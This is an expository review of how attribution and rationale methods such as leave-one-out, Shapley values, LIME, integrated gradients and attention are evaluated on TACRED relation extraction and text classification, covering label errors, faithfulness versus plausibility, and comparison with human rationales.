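# Evaluating explanation methods on relation extraction and text classification models

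## Relation extraction, text classification and what an explanation claims

Text classification means assigning one label from a fixed list to a piece of text. A classifier for film reviews takes "The plot drags, but the acting is superb" and outputs *positive* or *negative*. Modern classifiers are neural networks that learn the task from labelled examples, and they give no reason for the label they output. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods, which are meant to mark the words that mattered to a prediction. For this review, such a method might mark "superb". But the network may have relied on "acting" instead, because reviewers in its training data who mentioned the acting tended to be pleased. The explanation would then be wrong but still look sensible to a reader. Researchers evaluate explanations to find out when this happens.

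Relation extraction extracts facts from text as triplets of an entity, a relation and another entity. *A Comprehensive Survey on Relation Extraction* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2023) distinguishes pipeline systems, which find the entities first and then classify the relation between each pair, from joint systems, which do both at once. Given "ChatGPT is a chatbot launched by OpenAI", a pipeline system picks out the two names and then predicts the relation *product* between them. The benchmark experiments on explanation concern this classification step. The model receives a sentence with a subject and an object already marked, and predicts which relation the sentence states between them, or that it states none. This is a form of text classification strictly called relation classification, but the field mostly calls it relation extraction.

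### TACRED

*Position-aware Attention and Supervised Data Improve Slot Filling* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2017) introduced TACRED, one of the largest and most widely used benchmarks for relation extraction. Its 106,264 examples come from news and web text in TAC KBP, a yearly evaluation in which competing systems filled in facts about people and organisations. Each example is labelled with one of 41 relations, such as *per:city_of_birth* or *org:founded_by*, or with *no_relation*, which covers 79.5% of the dataset. A model that always answered *no_relation* would be right about four times in five, so researchers report F1 instead of accuracy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of relations the model names that are correct) and recall (the share of labelled relations it finds).

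In relation extraction, the label depends on the pair of entities as well as the sentence. One TACRED sentence begins "Irene Morgan Kirkaldy, who was born and reared in Baltimore", and goes on to mention Long Island, Queens and her second husband, Stanley Kirkaldy. The label is *per:city_of_birth* for Irene Morgan Kirkaldy and Baltimore, and *per:spouse* for her and Stanley Kirkaldy. A good explanation has to change with the pair too, from "born" to "husband". TACRED sentences average 36.4 words, so they usually contain many irrelevant words that an explanation could mark by mistake.

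The paper's supplement, *TACRED Data Collection and Validation*, describes two ways of labelling the examples. For some, an expert annotator had already confirmed the fact during an earlier evaluation, so workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, only had to find the sentence that expressed it and mark the two entities. For most examples, software paired up entity mentions, and a worker picked a relation from a list that fitted the two entity types, or picked none. One task in ten was a check with a known answer, and workers who failed more than a quarter of the checks had their work redone. Afterwards, one of the paper's authors reviewed 300 examples by hand and judged 93.3% of the labels correct. Agreement among the workers was more modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) on 761 pairs that five workers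 each labelled.

A TACRED record contains more than the words of a sentence. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "tacred"* shows the full record for a sentence that begins "Tom Thabane resigned in October last year to form the All Basotho Convention". The record lists the tokens, the positions of the subject (the party) and the object (Thabane), their types (ORGANIZATION and PERSON), and part-of-speech, entity and grammatical tags for every token. A model may use any of this information, and outputs a probability for each of the 42 labels. The label for this record is *org:founded_by*.

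Many models never receive the entities' names as input. Before training, Zhang and colleagues replaced each subject and object with a token for its type, so that "Bill was born in Seattle" becomes "SUBJ-PER was born in OBJ-CITY". They used this entity masking to give the model the entity types and to stop it from fitting its predictions to particular people and companies. Such fitting is easy on TACRED, where *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* (2023) counted just 420 names in the subject position across all 15,509 test sentences. Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning from Context or Names?* that relation models do rely on names when the input includes them.

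Zhou and Chen (2021), in *An Improved Baseline for Sentence-level Relation Extraction*, objected to masking because the types are coarse and a mask discards the information in a name. They kept the names, surrounded them with markers that give the type, and removed every test sentence containing any entity that appears in the training data. On the remaining 4,599 sentences, BERT-large, a pretrained language model, scored an F1 of 77.0 with names and 75.8 with masks. The gap was wider for RoBERTa-large, a related model, at 78.7 against 69.4, though RoBERTa handles newly invented tokens badly, and masks require them. Zhou and Chen concluded that what a model learns from names carries over to new ones. That may be true, but both models had been pretrained on a great deal of text before they were trained on TACRED, and many of the "new" names may have appeared in that text.

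Masking rules out the names as an explanation for a prediction but leaves the entity types, which are informative. A person paired with a city suggests birth, death or residence, and makes *org:founded_by* impossible even before the model uses the verb.

### Wrong labels

Two teams later rechecked TACRED's labels. In *TACRED Revisited*, Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020) could not recheck every example, so they ran 49 relation extraction models on the development and test sets and selected the roughly 5,000 examples that at least half of the models got wrong. Annotators with training in linguistics then relabelled these examples, changing 49.9% of the labels in the test portion and 52.1% in the development portion. In a control group that most of the models had got right, they changed 8.9% and 8.1%. About half of all the changes turned a relation into *no_relation*. For example, a sentence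 reporting the arrest of a man named Alan Gross at the Havana airport had the crowd label *per:cities_of_residence*.

With the corrected test labels, the mean F1 of the 49 models rose from 62.1 to 70.1. Some of that rise is due to how the examples were selected, since the annotators mainly checked those where models and labels disagreed. The revision rate of one half applies only to the examples they checked. Zhou and Chen report that this exercise found 6.62% of all development and test labels to be incorrect.

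*Re-TACRED* (Stoica, Platanios and Poczos, 2021) relabelled the whole dataset. The team used Mechanical Turk again, but admitted only workers with a perfect score on a qualification test and included a sentence with a known answer in every five. Workers could also report wrong entity types, which the team had found in about 5% of a sample of 1,000; the Thomas More Law Center, for example, was tagged as a person. Kappa rose to 0.77, and the new labels differ from the old ones in 23.9% of sentences.

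Stoica and colleagues call all of those old labels incorrect, which is too strong, because they also rewrote some of the definitions. If the pair is "Holly" and "her" in a sentence about Holly showing off her jewelry, the label is now *per:identity*, and sentences of this sort make up nearly a tenth of TACRED. An organisation now needs only a branch in a city, where the old relation asked for its headquarters. Changes like these help to explain why three quarters of the new team's corrections turned *no_relation* into a relation, the reverse of the main direction in Alt and colleagues' sample. (That sample also contained far fewer *no_relation* sentences to begin with.)

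The team dropped sentences in other languages and sentences with wrong entity boundaries. This left 91,467 sentences and 40 labels, and 63.2% of the sentences were labeled *no_relation*. On this version, three existing models gained an average of 14.3 F1 points, and the strongest, SpanBERT, rose from 69.7 to 85.3. The Stanford NLP Group, which created TACRED, now advises users to consider the corrected labels from *TACRED Revisited*.

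Wrong labels are especially harmful when evaluating explanations. Suppose a researcher asks people to mark the words that justify each label, and scores explanations by their overlap with those words. The Havana sentence has no such words, because being arrested at an airport is not evidence of living in the city. An annotator who marks "arrested at" anyway creates a reference explanation for a false label, and any method that disagrees with it loses points. The researcher could score only the predictions that match the label, but then the wrong labels would affect which predictions are scored.

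Even careful labelling can assign different relations to the same words. Alt and colleagues' annotators took "native of Potomac" as evidence of both birth and residence, whereas under Re-TACRED's definitions it supports only birth.

The problem also affects training. Zhou and Chen suspect that some crowd workers chose a relation by looking at the two entities without reading the whole sentence. A model that fits enough of these labels will also learn to decide from the entities. A correct explanation of that model would highlight the entities and not the verb, so it would score poorly when compared with the words a sensible person would choose.

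### Attributions, rationales and the two ways to be right

Most explanations of text classifiers are attributions, which give each word or token a score meant to show how much it mattered to the prediction. For "SUBJ-PER was born in OBJ-CITY", an attribution might give "born" 0.6, "in" 0.2 and "was" 0.02 (the figures are invented). A heat-map shows these scores as colours over the text. A rationale is a subset of the input words, without scores, offered as the reason for the prediction. In this example it might be "born in". Keeping only the highest-scoring words turns an attribution into a rationale, but someone has to decide how many to keep.

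Explanations also differ in where they come from. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied after training, so it can be used on existing models. A self-explaining model selects its own rationale as part of predicting. Tang and Surdeanu (2022), in *It Takes Two Flints to Make a Fire*, built one for TACRED in which one component labels the important words and another predicts the relation from those words and the two entities. Such a design still needs to be verified, even though it looks safer than a post-hoc method. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has verified it.

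Jacovi and Goldberg also treat a heat-map as a claim that some parts of the input were more relevant than others to the model's decision. Because the claim is about the model, it can be false even when the marked words are excellent evidence for the label. There are therefore two separate standards for an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model did, and plausibility is how well it matches what people consider a good reason.

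Suppose a model reads unmasked text and has memorised people's birthplaces. Whenever the two entities are Irene Morgan Kirkaldy and Baltimore, it predicts *per:city_of_birth*, regardless of the rest of the sentence. For the TACRED sentence about her, this prediction is correct. If an explanation method marks "born" and "in", almost any reader would approve, because those words justify the label. But the explanation is false for this model, which would still predict *per:city_of_birth* for a sentence in which Kirkaldy changes trains in Baltimore and the word "born" never appears. A faithful explanation would mark only the two names. Readers would rightly object that two names don't prove where anyone was born, and they would have found the model's defect, which the plausible explanation hides.

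The confusion can do more harm than a wrong birthplace. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it carries unwarranted legal weight.

A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. They imagine a system that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking explanations would accompany the correct answers, but the marks would reveal nothing about how the model decides. How much faithfulness requires is disputed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), for one, ties it to whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related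 inputs.

Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people, but they have no ground truth against which to measure faithfulness. They may be able to inspect all of the hundreds of millions of numbers inside a network, but those numbers do not come with a list of the words that mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that human judges cannot supply the list, since anyone who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need one. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes the difficulty of evaluation to this lack of ground-truth explanations. A thesis from November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still treats faithfulness as an open problem that researchers approach through proxies, each with its own assumptions.

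The proxies are of three kinds. Some researchers compare the words an explanation marks with words that people or hand-written rules have identified as the reason for the label. Others delete or mask words and measure how much the model's output changes. Others add a feature that determines the label to the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the explanation marks it.

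## How attribution methods score words

Researchers have invented dozens of ways to compute attribution scores, partly because "how much did this word matter?" has no single meaning. They have to choose whether to compare the word with a gap, a different word, or a slightly altered version of the same word. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of 105 works on the subject, concludes that every method requires such choices, so a heat-map means little unless its makers state them.

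The masked sentence "SUBJ-PER born in OBJ-CITY" is short enough to work through by hand. Suppose a model gives *per:city_of_birth* the following probabilities with context words removed and the two entities left in place (the numbers are invented).

| Context words kept | Probability of *per:city_of_birth* |
|---|---|
| "born" and "in" | 0.90 |
| "born" only | 0.80 |
| "in" only | 0.30 |
| neither | 0.10 |

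### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Leave-one-out, also known as occlusion, removes one word at a time and records how far the probability falls:

score(i) = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Here x is the full sentence and f(x) is the model's probability for the label. "Born" scores 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and "in" scores 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Scoring a sentence with n context words takes n + 1 runs of the model, which requires little compute. CXPlain, one of the methods Tang and Surdeanu compared on TACRED, relies on the same measurement but masks each token, whereas leave-one-out may delete it.

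The method fails when two words provide the same evidence. Tang and Surdeanu mention a sentence of the form "OBJ-PER is the CEO and president of SUBJ-ORG", in which either title is enough to establish the relation. Suppose the model's probability is 0.95 with either title or both, and 0.05 with neither. Removing only "CEO" or only "president" changes nothing, so both words score zero, even though removing both would lower the probability by 0.90.

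Shapley values avoid this. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. For a sentence, the method starts with no context words, adds them back one at a time, and records how much each one raises the probability. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. If "born" comes first, it adds 0.70 and "in" then adds 0.10. If "in" comes first, it adds 0.20 and "born" then adds 0.60. The averages are 0.65 for "born" and 0.15 for "in".

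The Shapley values differ from the leave-one-out scores because the two words' contributions overlap. Separately the words would add 0.70 and 0.20, but together they add only 0.80, so the overlap is 0.10. Leave-one-out measures what each word adds when the other is already present, so neither word gets credit for the overlap, and the scores sum to 0.70. Shapley values give each word half of the overlap, so they sum to 0.80, exactly the gap between the full sentence and the bare entities. In the example of the two titles, each word would get 0.45 instead of zero.

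For n context words the general formula is

φ(i) = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where S runs through every set of context words that excludes i, and |S| is the number of words in it. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the words in S come before i. The trouble is the number of sets. In a TACRED sentence of average length, the 34 or so context words form 17 billion combinations, each of which needs a run of the model.

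Lundberg and Lee (2017) gave the main argument for preferring Shapley values in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that, among methods that give each feature a score and add the scores up, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must sum to the model's output, a feature missing from the input must get a score of zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

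Their proof does not define what it means for a word to be absent, and Sarpong and Commey say this definition is often the most consequential choice in this family of methods. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, defines f(S) as the model's expected output given the words in S. Computing this exactly requires averaging over everything that could plausibly fill the gaps. After "born", a gap before a city would mostly contain "in", "near" or "outside", and the prediction would hardly change. Most implementations instead fill the gap from a fixed reference, as if words were independent of their neighbours. The two definitions agree only when the features are independent, which is never true of words in a sentence.

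### LIME and KernelSHAP

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which estimates the scores from a random sample of deletions. LIME deletes random sets of words from the sentence, runs the model on each damaged copy, and then fits a linear formula to the results:

g(z) = w(0) + w(1)z(1) + … + w(n)z(n)

Each z(i) is 1 if the copy contains word i and 0 if it does not. The fit weights each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original (cosine distance, for text) and σ sets how fast the weight falls as distance grows. To keep the explanation readable, LIME first selects at most K words, then fits coefficients for those alone and uses them as the scores.

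The short example has only four possible copies. In this illustration, the weights are again invented: 1 for the full sentence, 0.5 for each copy with one word missing, and 0.1 for the copy with only the entities. With these weights, the best fit gives "born" a score of 0.62 and "in" a score of 0.12. As the weight on the entities-only copy shrinks towards zero, these scores approach the leave-one-out scores of 0.60 and 0.10.

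Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make the same regression return Shapley values. A copy that keeps k of the n words must have the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. The weight is infinite for the full sentence and for the empty one, so the formula has to reproduce both outputs exactly. In the example it must begin at 0.10 and end at 0.90, and the coefficients come out as 0.65 and 0.15. This method is KernelSHAP, and it is what "SHAP" usually refers to when the model is a black box. LIME's fit has no such constraint: with the weights above, it predicts 0.907 for the full sentence, where the model gives 0.90.

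LIME and KernelSHAP are the same regression with different weights. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are heuristic, and they seem to be right, since nothing about a relation classifier determines σ. When the sentence is longer than a few words, both methods also depend on a random sample, so a second run can give different scores and even rank the words differently. Taking more samples reduces this variation slowly. When Shapley values are estimated from randomly chosen orderings, halving the typical error takes four times as many orderings. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, while a single explanation for a large image network took about ten minutes.

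Two details of LIME matter for relation extraction. In the original text version, each z(i) stands for a distinct word rather than a position, so both occurrences of "in" in "born in Ohio and raised in Texas" share one score. The random deletions also remove entities, not just context, unless the user prevents it.

### Adding words greedily

A search can also run in the opposite direction, starting with no words and adding them one at a time. In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) looked for the smallest set of words that leads to the same prediction as the full input. Finding this set exactly is intractable, so they approximated it greedily, at each step adding the word that most raises the prediction's probability. The output is a rationale, although the order in which words are added gives a rough ranking.

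Vafa and colleagues developed the method for language models and translation, and stopped the search as soon as the chosen words produced the original prediction. In the example, the search would add "born" and stop, because at 0.80 no other label can have a higher probability. Tang and Surdeanu adapted the method to TACRED but let the search continue as long as the probability kept rising, so their version would also add "in". With the same model and search, the change in stopping rule makes the rationale twice as long.

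With 34 context words, finding a three-word rationale takes 34 + 33 + 32 = 99 runs. The second stopping rule requires another 31 to find that no further word helps. The search can also miss words that work only in combination. If neither "passed" nor "away" raises the probability of a death relation by itself, the search won't favor either word as its first pick.

A more general difficulty is that the model has to make sensible predictions from one or two isolated words. Vafa and colleagues found that GPT-2, an early language model, did not do this. Given only the word "the" somewhere other than the first position, it predicted "the" again as the most likely next word. They fixed this by training the model further on inputs with randomly dropped words, which did not hurt its performance on complete text. However, the explanations then describe the further-trained model, which is not quite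 the same as the original.

### Gradients

Gradient methods need far fewer runs because they use the network's internal computations. A network first turns each token into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Unlike a word such as "born", these numbers can change by any amount, and the gradient is the rate at which the output changes in response. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network produce the gradient for every token at once.

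Since the gradient for a token is itself a list of several hundred numbers, a method has to reduce it to one. Gradient saliency does so directly, for example by adding up the entries or taking the length of the list. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*, add up the squares:

saliency(i) = Σ over j of ( ∂f / ∂e(i, j) )²

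where e(i, j) is the j-th number in the embedding of token i. Gradient times input multiplies each entry by the embedding's own value before adding:

score(i) = Σ over j of e(i, j) × ∂f / ∂e(i, j)

Saliency measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word's embedding. Gradient times input comes closer to measuring the word's contribution, because it estimates how much the output would change if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the output kept changing at its current rate.

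The output rarely keeps changing at its present rate. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, and x is responsible for the whole increase. But at x = 1 the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.034, so both gradient methods score x as nearly irrelevant. This problem, called saturation, is a particular concern for classifiers, because a model that assigns its label a very high probability is often on such a plateau.

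Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, deals with saturation by measuring the slope along the whole climb. The method moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline input x′ to the actual input x and averages the gradient on the way:

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂f( x′ + α(x − x′) ) / ∂x(i) dα

For text, x(i) is one number in a token's embedding, and the token's score is the sum of the results over that embedding. The scores of all the tokens add up to f(x) − f(x′). For Sarpong and Commey's curve, the method returns the full 0.993. Software approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking that the scores add up to f(x)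 − f(x′) and using more steps if they don't.

The four probabilities in the table do not determine any gradients, because they leave out everything between a present word and an absent one. But suppose a and b measure how far "born" and "in" are present, from 0 to 1, and the probability is

0.10 + 0.70a + 0.20b − 0.10ab

This formula reproduces all four rows of the table. Its slopes at the full sentence are 0.60 and 0.10, which are the leave-one-out scores, and its average slopes along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) are 0.65 and 0.15, which are the Shapley values. Real networks are much less regular, and these matches no longer hold. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, whereas Shapley values split it equally. They call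 a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

The weak point of integrated gradients is the baseline. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets half the credit for the output, but with (1, 0), the second gets all of it. Both attributions are valid, because each explains the change in output from a different baseline. A black picture is a natural baseline for images, but text has no obvious equivalent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that shuffling the words of a sentence may not produce grammatical text.

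Sundararajan and colleagues recommend setting every embedding to zero. They acknowledge that no possible sentence corresponds to this input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Normal vs. Adversarial*, followed this advice when they applied integrated gradients to models trained on TACRED and on Wiki80, another relation dataset. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, instead use padding tokens, the blanks that bring short texts up to a standard length. Their own method learns a mask that hides as much of the text as possible while keeping the label's score high, and fills the hidden parts with these tokens. Models learn to ignore padding during training, which seems a better justification than the tendency of unimportant words to have small embeddings.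 Still, a model trained with padding only at the end of a text may not treat it as neutral in the middle.

### Attention weights

The models in these experiments are mostly transformers, networks that update each token's vector by mixing in the vectors of other tokens. The attention weights are the proportions of the mixture. For a given token, the weight on token i is

weight(i) = exp(s(i)) / Σ over j of exp(s(j))

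where s(i) is a learned measure of how well the two tokens match. The weights are positive and sum to 1. Reading them off costs nothing beyond the forward pass that made the prediction. In their TACRED comparison, Tang and Surdeanu used the last layer of SpanBERT and took the weights for the special token at the start of the input, whose final vector the model classifies.

Attention weights have no sign and do not depend on the label being explained, so "born" gets the same score as a reason for *per:city_of_birth* and for *per:city_of_death*. By the last layer, the vector at the position of "born" also contains information from the words around it, so a high weight on that position does not necessarily mean a high weight on that word. Attention rollout is meant to correct for this. It averages each layer's weight matrix with the identity matrix, to account for the part of each vector that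 passes through unchanged, and multiplies the results across all layers. Researchers have long disputed whether any of these scores explain a prediction.

For transformer models of text, Sarpong and Commey list four preferred methods: integrated gradients on tokens, attention rollout, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. The last two pass the output score backwards through the network by rules that preserve its total. Tang and Surdeanu's comparison included none of the four, so its TACRED results cover somewhat older methods.

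### Choosing the output, the sign and the unit

Two researchers can run the same method on the same sentence and get different scores. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a ten-item reporting checklist, which begins with decisions that are easy to leave out of a paper.

The researcher has to choose which of the classifier's labels to explain, usually the predicted one. Tang and Surdeanu compute saliency scores for the predicted label, using the gradient of the highest probability, but they describe greedy addition as raising the probability of the correct label. When the model is wrong, these labels differ, and a word that supports one may count against the other.

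The researcher also has to choose between explaining the probability and explaining the logit, the raw score that the model computes for each label before converting all the scores into probabilities. After the conversion, each label's probability depends on the logits of all the labels. If "in" raises the logits for birth, death and residence in a city by the same amount, and these three relations already have nearly all the probability, their probabilities hardly change. "In" then gets a high score if the researcher explains the logit and almost none if they explain the probability. Brinner and Zarrieß describe the same contrast in their method, where maximising the label's log-probability marks the words that indicate only that label, while a score based on its logit alone marks everything relevant to it, including words that also suggest other labels.

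The scores also depend on the scale used for the model's output. Converting the probabilities in the example to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), changes the Shapley values to 3.31 and 1.08. This raises the share of "in" from 19% to 25% for the same model.

Some methods give negative scores to words that count against the label. In "SUBJ-PER, born in Ohio, died in OBJ-CITY", for example, "born" may well lower the probability of the predicted label, *per:city_of_death*, and a signed score would show this. But Li and colleagues score each token by the length of its vector of integrated gradients, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues add up squares. Both discard the sign, so "born" could rank beside "died" as an apparent reason for the prediction. Both also lose a main attraction of integrated gradients, which is that the scores add up to the model's output.

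Transformers often split an uncommon word into several tokens, while human annotators mark whole words as important. Suppose a model splits "headquartered" into three pieces with scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Adding them gives the word a score of 0.5, taking the largest gives 0.2 and taking the mean gives 0.17, so whether it outranks a neighbour with 0.3 depends on the rule. Adding preserves the total score but favours words with many pieces. Brinner and Zarrieß avoid this choice by giving all the pieces of a word the same mask value from the start.

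### From scores to a rationale

Many tests need a rationale, and the standard way to get one from scores is the top-k rule, which keeps the k highest-scoring words. For the short example, leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values all give "born" when k = 1 and "born in" when k = 2, so the differences between 0.60, 0.62 and 0.65 disappear. The differences between methods would remain in the example with two job titles, because leave-one-out gives both titles a score of zero, the same as the irrelevant words.

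In their automatic evaluation, where hand-written rules supplied the reference explanations, Tang and Surdeanu set k to the number of words in each sentence's reference. This favors the methods, as they acknowledge, because nobody would know that number when explaining a new prediction. It also makes precision and recall equal whenever a method returns exactly k words. In the comparison with human annotators, they fixed k at 3 for TACRED after tuning it to give these methods their best results.

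Requiring a method to return a fixed number of words, k, penalises reasons shorter than k. When "daughter" alone establishes *per:children*, a method that must return three words can have a precision of at most one third. LIME's limit of K words and greedy addition's stopping rule raise similar issues, so the length of an explanation usually reflects a chosen setting and rarely the number of words the model used.

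### Entities and *no_relation*

In relation extraction, unlike film-review classification, it matters whether the entities themselves can receive scores. In the worked example they could not, because they stayed in place throughout. From their types alone, the model gave the label a probability of 0.10. Shapley values start from this 0.10 and divide only the remaining 0.80 among the context words, so no word's score includes what the model infers from the presence of a person and a city. If the types alone had produced 0.70, the context words would have shared only 0.20, but a heat-map scaled to its largest value could look exactly the same.

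One can also score the entities and then ignore them. Li and colleagues computed integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline, which removes the entities along with the other tokens, and then left out the entity tokens when they picked the three highest-scoring tokens. Tang and Surdeanu also ignored the entity tokens when choosing the top words, to make the comparison fair. This procedure can rank the context words differently from one that holds the entities fixed, because the score of "born" then depends not only on its effect when SUBJ-PER and OBJ-CITY are present, but also on the model's behaviour when they are partly or wholly missing and the task hardly makes sense. To hold the entities fixed in integrated gradients, one can give them their real embeddings in the baseline. The factor x(i) − x′(i) is then zero for them, and the other scores sum to the effect of the context.

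Zhang, Wang and colleagues, by contrast, counted an attribution as good if it gave the entities high scores. They trained models on two other relation datasets, NYT10 and WebNLG. These models received plain text with no entities marked and had to name every relation in it, so finding the entities was arguably part of the task. TACRED marks the entity pair in the input, so the same scoring there would reward an explanation for highlighting entities the model had already been given.

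Attribution methods have even more trouble with the label *no_relation*. They score the words in a sentence, but a model usually predicts *no_relation* because certain words are absent. Li and colleagues show a TACRED sentence in which Mia Farrow "had" Vidal Sassoon give her a certain look. The model correctly predicted *no_relation*, but when an automatic attack replaced "had" with "birth", making the sentence ungrammatical, the prediction became *per:parents*. The reason for the first prediction, as far as there is one, is that the sentence contained nothing like "birth", so it would be strange to attribute that prediction to "had".

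Suppose *no_relation* has a probability of 0.97 for the full sentence and 0.95 for the bare entities. The Shapley values of all the context words then sum to 0.02, but the top-k rule still returns k words. Scores can be more informative when the entity types alone suggest a relation. If *no_relation* has a probability of only 0.30 for the bare entities, some context words must have led the model to reject the relation, and the scores can help identify them.

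Tang and Surdeanu's model uses a separate classifier to decide first whether a sentence states any relation. Their evaluation used only sentences with a relation label or a predicted relation, so it does not show how well any method explains *no_relation*. A researcher who needs such explanations could instead attribute the score of the highest-scoring relation other than *no_relation* and look for words with negative scores, but would have to justify choosing that relation.

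## Comparing explanations with words chosen by people or rules

The most direct way to score an explanation is to compare its words with a reference explanation. The reference comes either from people who highlight text or from hand-written extraction rules applied automatically. Researchers often call it the ground truth, which is misleading because nobody has established that the model used the words in the reference.

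TACRED has no reference rationales. In *Think Rationally about What You See*, Hu, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained a model to reduce the sentences in TACRED and its relabelled versions to rationales, and they name this lack of references as one of their two main obstacles.

### Measuring overlap

Suppose people mark "born in" in the sentence "SUBJ-PER was born in OBJ-CITY.", and a method returns "born", "was" and the full stop. One of the three returned tokens is in the reference, so token precision is 1/3. The method found one of the two reference tokens, so token recall is 1/2. Token F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.4. A shorter formula gives the same result:

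F1 = 2 × shared tokens / (returned tokens + reference tokens) = 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4

Overlap F1 compares whole spans of text. The ratio of intersection to union for two spans is the number of tokens they share divided by the number that either covers. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) counts a returned span as a match if this ratio exceeds 0.5 for some reference span, and then computes F1 from the matches. In the example, "was born" and "born in" share one token and cover three, so the ratio is 0.33. The full stop doesn't match anything either, so overlap F1 is zero. If the method had returned only "was born in", the ratio would be 0.67 and overlap F1 would be 1, despite the superfluous "was", which would lower token F1 to 0.8. Overlap F1 suits highlighted phrases and sentences better than attribution scores, which tend to pick out scattered words.

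The area under the precision-recall curve can be computed without choosing a length for the explanation. Tokens are added in order of their scores, and precision and recall are recorded after each one. Suppose the order is "born", "was", the full stop, "in". Precision is 1 at the first reference token and 2/4 at the second, and the average of the two, a common way to compute the area, is 0.75. A random order of these four tokens would average 0.68, because half of them are in the reference. DeYoung and colleagues report random scores for comparison, which are needed to interpret the results. On CoS-E, a set of short commonsense questions, a random order scored 0.594, higher than gradients at 0.585 and LIME at 0.544.

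### What people marked in ERASER

ERASER is a collection of seven datasets with human rationales, covering film reviews, fact checking, reading comprehension, commonsense questions, inference between sentences and reports of clinical trials. None is a relation extraction dataset. Texts average 16 tokens in e-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and 4,761 in Evidence Inference, which uses full articles about trials. In most of the datasets, the rationales are whole sentences.

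The words people highlight depend on their instructions. In e-SNLI, annotators had to highlight a word in the first sentence if the second followed from it, and a word in both if the two contradicted each other. If the sentences were neutral, they could highlight words only in the second. An explanation of a *neutral* prediction that marks words in the first sentence therefore loses points because of this rule.

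Annotators also often stop once they have marked enough evidence to justify the label. If a critic praises a film in five places, an annotator may mark only two of them to support the label *positive*. A method that marks one of the other three then loses precision even though it found real evidence. DeYoung and colleagues paid for exhaustive annotation of some of the test data in three datasets, including Movie Reviews, so that recall could be measured meaningfully on that data.

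Agreement between annotators ranged from a kappa of 0.62 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, to 0.85 on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. On BoolQ, the average annotator had a token F1 of 0.62 against the majority vote of three people, including that annotator, so it would be unreasonable to expect an automatic method to score much higher.

The benchmark also gave an early sign that explanations can agree with people without being faithful to the model. Measured by area under the curve, attention weights agreed with the human rationales better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets. But when DeYoung and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring tokens and measured the fall in the model's probability, LIME did better than attention on all seven. They suggest that attention may give plausible explanations that are not faithful. Deletion has its own problems, so LIME's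 better score is not conclusive, but the two tests clearly measure different things.

### Why human rationales make an imperfect standard

In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) evaluated human rationales themselves instead of using them to judge explanations. On six datasets, they checked whether a model makes the same prediction from only the words people marked, and whether removing those words changes the prediction. The human rationales often did poorly.

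Some failures occurred because annotators missed relevant words. One FEVER example pairs a passage about the album *No Way Out* with the claim that it came out in 1997. The annotator didn't mark the album's title, and when the model was given only the marked words, its probability for its prediction fell by 0.995. In a comment from a dataset of personal attacks on Wikipedia, the annotator marked only one of two insults, despite instructions to mark every attack. Removing the marked insult lowered the probability by 0.001, since the other insult was enough to support the prediction.

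In other cases the marked words were right and the model was flawed. One text describes a man who "sits on a couch", and the claim is that he is lying down. The annotator marked the words that conflict, but the model had not learned that they conflict. An explanation method that correctly reported that this model ignores the conflict would still score badly against the marked words.

Carton and colleagues also found that, in the three datasets that involve classifying a single text, they could remove many of the marked words at random and the rest would still support the prediction. When any one of several words would be enough, an annotator's choice among them is partly arbitrary.

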